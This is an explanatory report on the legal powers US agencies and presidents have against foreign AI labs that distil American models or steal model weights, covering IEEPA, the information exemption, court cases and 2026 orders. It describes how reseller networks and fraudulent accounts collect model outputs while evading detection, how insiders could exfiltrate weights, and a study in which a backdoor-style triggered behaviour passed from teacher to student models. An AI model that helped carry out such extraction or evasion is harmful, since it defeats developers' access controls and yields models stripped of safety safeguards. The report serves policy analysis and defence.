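# Executive orders and other US measures against foreign theft of AI models: what they can reach

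## How AI models are taken and which US agencies can respond

The US government tries to stop companies abroad from copying American AI models through executive orders (written presidential directives to the executive branch), export listings, sanctions, prosecutions and trade restrictions. Most of these companies are Chinese. Since early 2026 the leading US developers have accused several of them of putting questions to American models on a very large scale and training rival models on the answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Someone could also steal a model outright. The word "theft" often covers both,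 but the taker gets something quite different in each case and depends on the United States afterwards to a different degree.

### Closed models, weights and outputs

The AI models in dispute are computer programs that take in text, images or other data and produce a response. Their abilities depend mainly on their weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Developers set these numbers by training the model on huge amounts of data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Building a leading model this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The trained weights are stored in a file. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology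 and security, says this file is likely to be several terabytes for today's leading models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without its owner.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone may download, run and alter these open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers under its own control or a trusted cloud company's, and sells responses. Customers reach the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another and receive replies. The customer sends a question, or prompt, and receives the output, while the weights stay on the servers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga's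 bill, similarly defines a closed-source model as one whose owner withholds technical information such as the weights, sets the terms of use, and offers an interface that does not let outsiders host the model themselves.

Outputs therefore leave a closed model all day long, because they are what the developer sells. The weights should never leave at all.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer first chooses a skill, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, and gathers a large set of prompts that exercise it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that developers can target particular abilities by choosing what to ask and how often. The developer then stores each prompt with the teacher's answer and discards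 answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written.

The student is then trained, most simply by supervised fine-tuning. The training software gives the student a prompt and calculates the probability the student assigns to each successive word of the teacher's answer. It then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that answer more probable. After thousands of these adjustments, the student answers new questions of the same kind roughly as the teacher would.

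Training on another model's answers can take surprisingly few examples. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and describe one university project from 2024 in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. Bengio and colleagues cite work that used as few as 1,000 examples. The method saves money because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

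Besides imitation, CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to create practice tasks, write out chains of reasoning, clean training data and grade a student model's work. In grading, the student attempts a problem, the stronger model (the teacher) marks the attempt, and training reinforces approaches that earn good marks. The student may never see a solution by the teacher, so a rule that covered only copying answers would not cover grading.

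### When distillation is unauthorised

Distillation is legitimate in itself. Large developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, and academics distil other companies' models for research, generally without objection. Distillation becomes unauthorised when it violates the model owner's terms or access limits. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, restrict the use of their outputs to build competing systems.

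Where exactly the wrong lies is less settled than the official language suggests. For Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, it lies in the organised fraud by which some labs obtain access. He thinks a ban on the technique would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can rearrange a model's outputs into training data. Huizenga's bill draws the line further out. Its term is "model extraction attack", and any one of three circumstances is enough: getting round the owner's access controls, using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs. A foreign customer who signed up under its own name, paid its bills and then broke the no-training clause would fall under the bill and outside Fedasiuk's complaint. (Whether any of this is theft in the legal sense is a separate matter, and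 LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law.)

The disputed campaigns tend to involve concealment as well as breach of terms. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so a lab there that wants Claude's outputs has to go through an intermediary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial resellers that run large networks of accounts, mix the lab's requests with those of unrelated customers, and replace accounts as the developer closes them. A reseller can hide who is asking, but the developer still receives the prompts because the model needs them to respond.

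### What the second model gains

A student model trained by distillation has its own design and weights, not the teacher's, and its developer still needs computing power, other data and competent engineers. Toner describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip certain phases of development, and says that it cannot take a model wholesale. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it also cannot directly advance the best models, though it can spread their capabilities to many more developers. If the developer publishes the student's weights, other labs can distil from the student without any contact with an American company.

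Student models learn unevenly from their teachers, and sometimes in odd ways. For *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teacher models on questions from standard tests, then trained students on the teachers' outputs about other things. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose for every student, including those trained only on sequences of numbers from the teacher. The researchers also planted a hidden habit in the teacher, a refusal set off by a particular trigger. That habit passed only weakly through the outputs, but much more strongly when the student could learn from the teacher's scores for every possible next word, which a closed model's customers seldom receive in full.

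Anthropic warns that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that US developers install to prevent, for example, help with biological weapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this warning, but it is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about behaviour that those answers don't show. A lab that asks only programming questions, for instance, will collect few refusals. The new model's developer would have to add its own safeguards.

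It is harder to tell how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The September advisory calls it the core of the named companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the collecting. But scale is better evidence of what a lab was willing to spend than of what it gained. CNAS similarly argues that firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly keep paying for something useless, but concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data. Just Security notes that the gain probably also varies with the skill targeted and the lab's ability to absorb what it collects. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, and Fedasiuk expects that ending it would slow them without stopping them.

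Reporting from November 2026 fits that more moderate view. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with one Chinese lab partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay of the lab's next flagship model. The claim comes from a single anonymous source, but it suggests that the outputs are useful to the labs that collect them, and that a lab without them continues its work more slowly.

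### Theft of the weights

Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without permission, either by breaking into the developer's systems or with the help of someone who already has access. The thief gets the model with every ability it had when it was copied, without needing a research team, months of work or the money to train it. The thief can also modify the model, remove its safeguards and build on it. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a thief lacks the reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution that a legitimate developer has.

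They also note that, as of December 2025, no publicly documented case of weight theft had been confirmed. But insider theft of other confidential AI information is a proven risk. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under the Economic Espionage Act for taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips.

Protecting a model's weights and protecting its outputs require very different defences. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, recommends hardware that physically limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At 100 kilobytes a second, a three-terabyte file would take nearly a year to copy out, which gives the developer time to notice. This approach depends on the model being far larger than the outputs that have to cross the same boundary. A developer cannot protect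 its outputs this way, because customers pay to receive them and 10,750 worked answers make a small file. It has to judge who is asking and why, at the risk of turning away honest customers.

### Two standing examples

Two invented cases will serve to test each legal instrument.

In the reseller example, a lab in China wants a model that writes better software. A US developer has the best one, but does not sell to China and forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs. The lab pays a reseller in a third country, which holds many accounts under other names, some with the developer and some with a US cloud company that also serves the model. The developer may see little of the traffic that goes through the cloud company. The reseller forwards the lab's prompts and returns the model's answers. The lab trains its own model on those answers, without obtaining the US model's weights,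 and offers the result to customers around the world.

The third country might well be Singapore. CNAS found signs that resellers' servers cluster there and in Hong Kong. The server location matters legally because Huizenga's bill counts Hong Kong as part of China but does not name Singapore as a country of concern.

In the copied-weights example, an employee of the US developer, or an intruder in its network, copies the weights of an unreleased model to a server abroad. A company there runs the model on its own chips. The company has no account with the developer and sends it no requests.

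### The agencies and the limits of their reach

Six agencies hold most of the relevant powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology. It can place a foreign company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send the company anything the EAR covers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It can forbid Americans to deal with a foreign company and freeze the company's property within US reach. The State Department can raise thefts with other governments and press a reseller's host country to enforce its own laws. The Justice Department prosecutes fraud, computer intrusion and trade-secret theft, and asks foreign authorities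 for evidence and arrests. The International Trade Commission, an independent agency, can bar imports when it finds that they involve unfair competition, such as trade-secret theft. The US Trade Representative can investigate a foreign government's unfair practices and respond with tariffs.

The reseller example shows a gap in these powers. The lab, its engineers and its bank are in China, and the reseller is in a third country. A US prosecutor can charge the engineers, but no Chinese official has to hand them over. The Chinese government has also shown little inclination to act itself. AsiaOne reports that when US Commerce officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique, said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, and made no concrete commitments.

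US law most reliably reaches the American companies involved: the developer, the cloud company, the banks that clear dollar payments and the chip makers. Sanctions directly bind US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States. Even CNAS, which urges the president to declare a national emergency over distillation, accepts that restrictions under such an order would apply only to US persons and people on US territory. These rules can change what a company in China does only to the extent that the company needs something Americans supply or fears losing something it keeps within their reach.

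A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an example of the indirect method. It imposes licence requirements meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in data centres outside China. The rule makes computing power for training harder to rent but does not forbid distillation.

The leverage from this dependence differs sharply between the two examples. The lab behind the reseller has to keep collecting answers, because each new American model makes the ones it already has less valuable. Anthropic saw one lab redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Cutting off access can therefore hurt such a lab. The company with the copied weights needs nothing more from the developer, and no order can recover the file. But it still needs chips to run the model, and perhaps foreign customers and a bank that handles dollars.

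## What an executive order can and cannot do

A president can use an executive order to tell the Treasury to prepare sanctions or the Attorney General to prioritize certain prosecutions, and the officials must comply if the instruction is lawful. An AI lab in China and an AI developer in San Francisco don't work for the president, so an order can change what they may do only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power.

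### Where an order gets its legal force

The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a strike threatened to stop steel production, and President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Truman had no statute to rely on, so the government's lawyers argued from the president's general executive power and role as commander in chief. The Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such an order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and found support in neither.

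Later courts have made more use of Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has done:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on constitutional powers alone, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
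- Congress has expressed or implied its opposition. The president can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already passed statutes on when the government could seize private property, and Truman had followed none of them.

Orders against model theft could fall into any of the three categories. If the president freezes a Chinese lab's American bank account under IEEPA, the emergency statute behind most sanctions, the order is in the strongest category because Congress granted the power. An order that made every US developer check its customers' passports, with no statute behind it, would be in the zone of twilight at best. It would also look uncomfortably like the steel case, since the president would be telling private companies how to run their business. An order that used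 IEEPA to restrict something Congress had exempted from it would be in the weakest category.

A president can sometimes win in the middle category. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court reviewed the orders that carried out the agreement to free American hostages in Iran. It found that IEEPA authorised the transfer of frozen Iranian assets. It found no statute that specifically authorised suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, but upheld the suspension too, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements by earlier presidents. Distillation is too new to have a comparable history of congressional acceptance.

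### Whom an order binds

An executive order binds federal agencies directly, but it cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. Often the agency already has the power and needs no order. The Commerce Department, for example, can add a company to the Entity List or restrict chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In such cases, the president can use an order to make the action a priority, set a deadline, or settle a disagreement between departments.

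Executive orders can also affect companies through their government contracts. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops the federal government from using AI models with ideological biases. The order gave developers that wanted federal customers a reason to avoid such biases, though it didn't forbid anyone to build a biased model. A president could similarly make better protection against distillation a condition of federal AI contracts. This would influence the leading US developers only to the extent that they valued the government's business.

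An executive order can bind private US persons when the president uses a power that Congress has delegated. The main example is a sanctions order under IEEPA. Once the Treasury names a foreign company under such an order, US banks must refuse that company's payments, even if they have no contract with the government.

Executive orders are hardest to apply to foreigners abroad because they affect them only through their property and dealings within US reach. In the reseller example, the president could stop the US developer and the US cloud company from serving the reseller, and could freeze any money it kept in an American bank. The president could not make the reseller hand over its records or make the lab delete a model.

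The president who issued an order, or any successor, can also revoke it with a signature. This makes an order useful in bargaining, because the president can offer to withdraw it, but a foreign lab may reasonably decide to wait for it to be revoked.

### How IEEPA works

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to restrain emergency powers. Its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, had grown from a wartime law into a general tool for controlling international transactions, and congressional investigators had found that the country had been in a declared emergency for more than 40 years. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history for the Congressional Research Service, describes how Congress paired IEEPA with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to add reporting duties and time limits. Presidents have still used IEEPA often and broadly.

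To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president must then declare a national emergency over that threat and may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with it. A different threat requires a new declaration.

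Distillation meets the foreign-source requirement fairly easily when a lab in China directs the campaign, even if some of the accounts are American. The requirement that the threat be "unusual and extraordinary" is harder to meet, because distillation is an everyday technique and the dispute could be described as hard commercial competition with some broken contracts. The government would answer that the threat lies in the scale, the concealment and the possible military use of the results. It would probably win, because courts have rarely questioned a president's judgement that an emergency exists. The president might also rely on an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one, such as the emergency over malicious cyber activity in Executive Order 13694 of 2015.

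IEEPA's central power covers transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The act does not let the president regulate foreign conduct as such. Either the person dealing in the property or the property itself must also be subject to US jurisdiction. In sanctions practice, "property" includes contracts and services as well as money and goods, so it would cover the reseller's prepaid credit with the US developer and its contract with the cloud company.

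But not everything counts as property under IEEPA. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. Part of the service consisted of programs on a public network that nobody could alter or remove any longer. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these programs were not property under the act, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them.

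Like the developers of those programs, the developer of published model weights cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Unlike them, it may still own something, because it may hold copyright and may have attached licence conditions. If the Treasury froze a Chinese lab's property, the order would clearly cover the lab's bank accounts and contracts within US reach. It is debatable whether the order would also cover a copy of the lab's model already on a computer in Texas.

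In a typical sanctions order, the president describes the conduct that can lead to sanctions and delegates the choice of targets to the Treasury, which consults other departments. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, then names particular companies or people. Anyone who wilfully breaks the resulting rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The statute caps civil penalties at $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

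The Treasury can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. This matters for distillation, where the buyer hides behind other people's names. If OFAC sanctioned the lab in the reseller example, the US developer could break the law by answering prompts from accounts it had failed to connect with the lab, so part of the legal risk would fall on the victim. The Treasury could reduce that risk through its enforcement policy or by issuing general licences, which permit specified kinds of transaction.

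Foreigners can also violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), because it forbids causing a violation. A foreign reseller that tricked an American bank into processing a forbidden payment might face charges. The government would still have to find the reseller's owner in a country that would arrest them.

An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires little more than notifying Congress and publishing the notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Some experts cited by Casey and colleagues consider renewal a formality, and the record supports them. By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force, including the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

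Congress originally intended a vote of both chambers to be enough to end an emergency, without the president's agreement. After a Supreme Court decision made such votes unconstitutional, Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Until 2023, Congress had never tried to terminate an IEEPA emergency. An order on model theft would therefore probably last as long as presidents wanted it to.

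**Court review.** Judges are more willing to examine how an official used emergency powers than whether there was an emergency. A company can argue that an agency went beyond the statute, acted without adequate reasons, or violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court accepted an argument of the first kind in February 2026, when it held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

Constitutional arguments are harder for a lab with no presence or property in the United States, because courts have generally not extended the right to fair procedure to such companies. A foreign-owned company with American property is in a better position. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had used a different statute to order a Chinese-owned company to sell its interests in American wind farms, and a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified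 evidence and respond to it. A Chinese AI lab with a California subsidiary would probably try the same argument.

### The exemption for information

Congress has exempted several things from IEEPA, and the most important here is information. Under an amendment that Representative Howard Berman sponsored in 1988, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress widened the exemption in 1994 to cover any format and means of transmission, whether or not the exchange is commercial. The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs.

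The exemption does not protect exports that the government controls under certain provisions of export law, mainly for national security, nonproliferation or counterterrorism. It also does not protect acts that violate the espionage chapter of the federal criminal code, which deals with defence secrets. Trade secret theft is in a separate chapter, so the espionage exception would not by itself cover a stolen commercial model.

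#### The 2020 TikTok rulings

The government's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok failed because of the exemption. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which transactions to forbid. The order relied on an emergency that Trump had declared the year before over foreign communications technology. The Commerce Department left watching TikTok legal but told American companies to stop offering the app in their app stores and, from November, to stop providing it with hosting and other network services.

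TikTok sued in Washington, and three TikTok creators sued in Pennsylvania. In the Washington case, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to begin. In the Pennsylvania case, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the hosting restrictions at the end of October, and Nichols did the same in December.

The government argued that it was regulating business services and that the videos were unaffected. Both judges thought this argument would probably fail. TikTok carried films, photographs and text between Americans and people in other countries, so restrictions meant to stop it from operating in the United States at least indirectly regulated informational materials. Nichols also thought Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider obvious alternatives to a ban.

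These rulings deserve some weight, but they were preliminary decisions by two trial judges about who was likely to win. President Biden revoked the order in June 2021, before an appeals court ruled. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The Berman Amendment didn't prevent Congress from doing this because it restricted only the president's powers under IEEPA.

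#### Could published weights be exempt?

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model by unauthorised distillation and publishes the weights, and the president then uses IEEPA to forbid Americans from downloading them and American websites from hosting them. This order would closely resemble the TikTok order, especially for the websites, which would be in much the same position as the app stores.

Someone challenging the order would have a good argument from the statute's text. A weights file is a collection of numbers that was complete before the American user asked for it, and downloading it from abroad is an import. The statute covers information in any format and names CD-ROMs, which often carry software. The exceptions for controlled goods apply to exports, so they would not help the government.

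The government would reply that every kind of content on the statutory list is something that people read, watch, look at or listen to. People run a weights file to do work for them rather than read it, so it is closer to a machine than to a publication. TikTok's users were also exchanging their own expression, whereas a model is one company's product.

*United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) gives the government some support. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, had marketed planning software to customers in Iran and argued that the exemption protected him. The appeals court upheld his conviction. It accepted an OFAC rule that limits the exemption to material already complete at the time of the transaction. That rule excluded software that the seller would adapt for a customer.

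But published weights are complete, so they would pass that test. The court also deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the statute, a kind of deference the Supreme Court ended in 2024. No court has yet decided whether the exemption covers weights. A person who downloads a free, finished model seems to have the better argument, but that argument weakens quickly if they pay the lab to customise the model or run it for them.

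The same distinction helps the government act against distillation itself. Although the answers a US developer sells are text, they don't exist when the customer pays for them. The developer's computers produce them on request, which makes the sale look like a service rather than an export of information and puts it outside the exemption under OFAC's rule. So a president who used IEEPA to stop American companies from answering a named lab's prompts would probably have a stronger legal case than one who used it to keep that lab's published model out of the country.

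### What the White House ordered in 2026

#### The science office's memorandum of April

The administration's first formal statement on distillation was NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of departments and agencies dated 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed it, not the president, so it is not an executive order, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. A presidential memorandum can have the same legal force as an executive order, because the president's authority matters more than the name of the document. But Kratsios's office advises the president and has no power of its own to sanction a company or restrict an export.

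Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments. The government would:

- share information with US AI companies about the tactics and actors involved
- enable the companies to coordinate with each other against the campaigns
- work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping them
- explore measures to hold foreign actors accountable.

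Kratsios's memorandum makes a strong accusation, but its commitments are much milder. He wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", in a passage that Asia Times quotes, and of coordinated campaigns by entities based mainly in China. Three of the commitments concern help for American companies, and the fourth is a promise to explore. Defense One (2026) points out that the memorandum named no company, although Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax two months earlier. The press still took the memorandum as a strong move. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026), an Associated Press report, is typical.

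Opinions differ on whether the vagueness was a fault. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, calls for further policy with specific accountability mechanisms and a link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* treats the open wording as useful, because a government that has not committed to a penalty can withhold it in exchange for better behaviour. This works only if the labs believe a penalty is coming. Just Security concedes that sceptics can point to a long record of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual-property theft, and that the April steps did not yet impose any penalties.

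The second commitment also ran into a limit on presidential power. Developers could catch resellers sooner if they told each other about suspicious accounts, but competitors who share information risk breaking antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. Just Security reports that uncertainty about this was holding the companies back in April. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. A president can press for such guidance, which would tell companies what the two agencies are unlikely to challenge but would not stop private parties from suing. Companies would need Congress to pass a law protecting them from those suits, which Just Security also recommends.

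The executive branch can use diplomacy and public warnings without a new statute or an emergency. On 24 April, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and sent Beijing a formal message. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their joint advisory in September.

#### The order of 2 June

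President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the sections that follow do not address model theft.

Most of the instructions concern computer security. Agencies must strengthen federal networks, make it easier for organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive tools, and form a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws. More secure software might make a break-in at an AI developer less likely, but the president does not specifically assign any agency to protect model weights.

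The order also sets up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and they can help choose those partners. The framework includes requirements for cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but these apply to the access that developers give the government. The president expressly rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models, and a developer with poor security can decline to take part in the framework.

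Under the order's section on crime, the Attorney General must give priority to enforcing the federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. A prosecutor might consider these laws, among others, against a reseller with false accounts, but the priority applies to people who use AI to damage a computer or gain illegal access to it, or who use AI during such access to commit another crime. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Skadden, likewise describes the provision as a priority for prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks.

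An intruder who used an AI agent to break into a developer's network and copy the weights would fit the order's terms. An employee who copied them onto a drive probably would not, though prosecutors could still charge the employee under existing law. A reseller's case is less clear. It uses AI by sending prompts to a model, and a prosecutor might argue that this involves illegal access to the developer's computers. That argument depends on whether using a false name or breaking the terms of service makes the access illegal. The order cannot settle that question, because only Congress and the courts decide what the criminal statutes cover.

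Trump opens the June order by citing only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a general formula that suits instructions to agencies. A president who imposes sanctions normally cites IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act by name and declares an emergency or refers to an existing one. Trump does neither in the June order, and the order does not contain the word "distillation".

#### After June

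The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued later in June on AI in defence and intelligence, does mention distillation. Trump gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships that would help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may provide threat intelligence, vetting of personnel and better security for data centres, so they could also make weight theft harder. The agencies are under orders to guard leading models from foreign adversaries, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports, but the partnerships are for "willing" companies, and the memorandum contains no penalty for a foreign lab.

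International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026) reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over the "theft" of American models. His statement had no legal effect, although it may have worried the Chinese labs' bankers.

Two announcements in the autumn were less relevant than they sounded. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It appears to be the order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, tells agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on social media. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that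 he did not say what powers it would have.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy aimed specifically at distillation and had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over it. The Commerce Department imposed the November limits on remote access to advanced chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026) through export rules, using authority Congress had already granted.

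## Proving who took what

Before the Commerce Department can list a foreign AI lab, or the Treasury can freeze its money, officials have to connect that lab to conduct the law covers. They must show that someone collected a model's outputs or copied its weights without permission, and identify who did it. For some measures, they also need to know what the taker gained or whether a government was involved.

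### How much proof each measure needs

The Entity List has the lowest threshold. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax already appears to be enough to meet this standard. That is probably right, because the Commerce Department would not have to show that a lab's model improved or that Beijing approved. Congress has also exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency action, so a listed company has few chances to contest the facts.

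The Treasury bases a sanctions decision on a file of evidence called the administrative record. If the sanctioned company sues, a judge asks whether the evidence in the file could reasonably support the decision and whether the Treasury explained how. The file can include press reports and second-hand statements, and IEEPA lets the government show classified parts to the judge alone. But the Treasury generally can't defend its decision with evidence it finds afterwards.

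To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must convince every juror beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed each element of the crime. The defence can inspect and challenge the evidence, so a developer might have to reveal how it detects resellers. An indictment requires only probable cause. Prosecutors can therefore charge an engineer in China on evidence that might not be enough for a conviction.

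A foreign government's role matters for only some measures. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. They don't have to show this for ordinary trade-secret theft. The US Trade Representative must also identify something a foreign government did, or failed to do, before imposing tariffs over unfair practices.

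### What the developers have disclosed

Most of the public evidence comes from three American companies. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. Most of the hostile activity OpenAI saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but, as CNAS notes, did not explicitly name those responsible.

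Anthropic has published the most detail. In February it accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's answer. In June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the letter's figures. On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven labs.

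| Lab | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June); over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
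| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | none | no count |

These numbers are hard to add up or compare. The two Alibaba periods overlap, and Anthropic observed DeepSeek for two weeks but Moonshot for three months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington policy organisation SCSP, treats Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also treats them as lower bounds, since a developer can count only what it detects.

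An exchange also does not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training, but it may have used others only to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its about 3 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

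### From an account to a lab

CNAS divides the evidence a developer can see into four kinds: what users ask for in their prompts, who opened and paid for the account, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. Prompts are the best evidence of purpose. For example, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and such reasoning is useful for training another model. But a single prompt proves little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that every common method of extracting a model's reasoning also has innocent uses. Anthropic therefore relies on repetition, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

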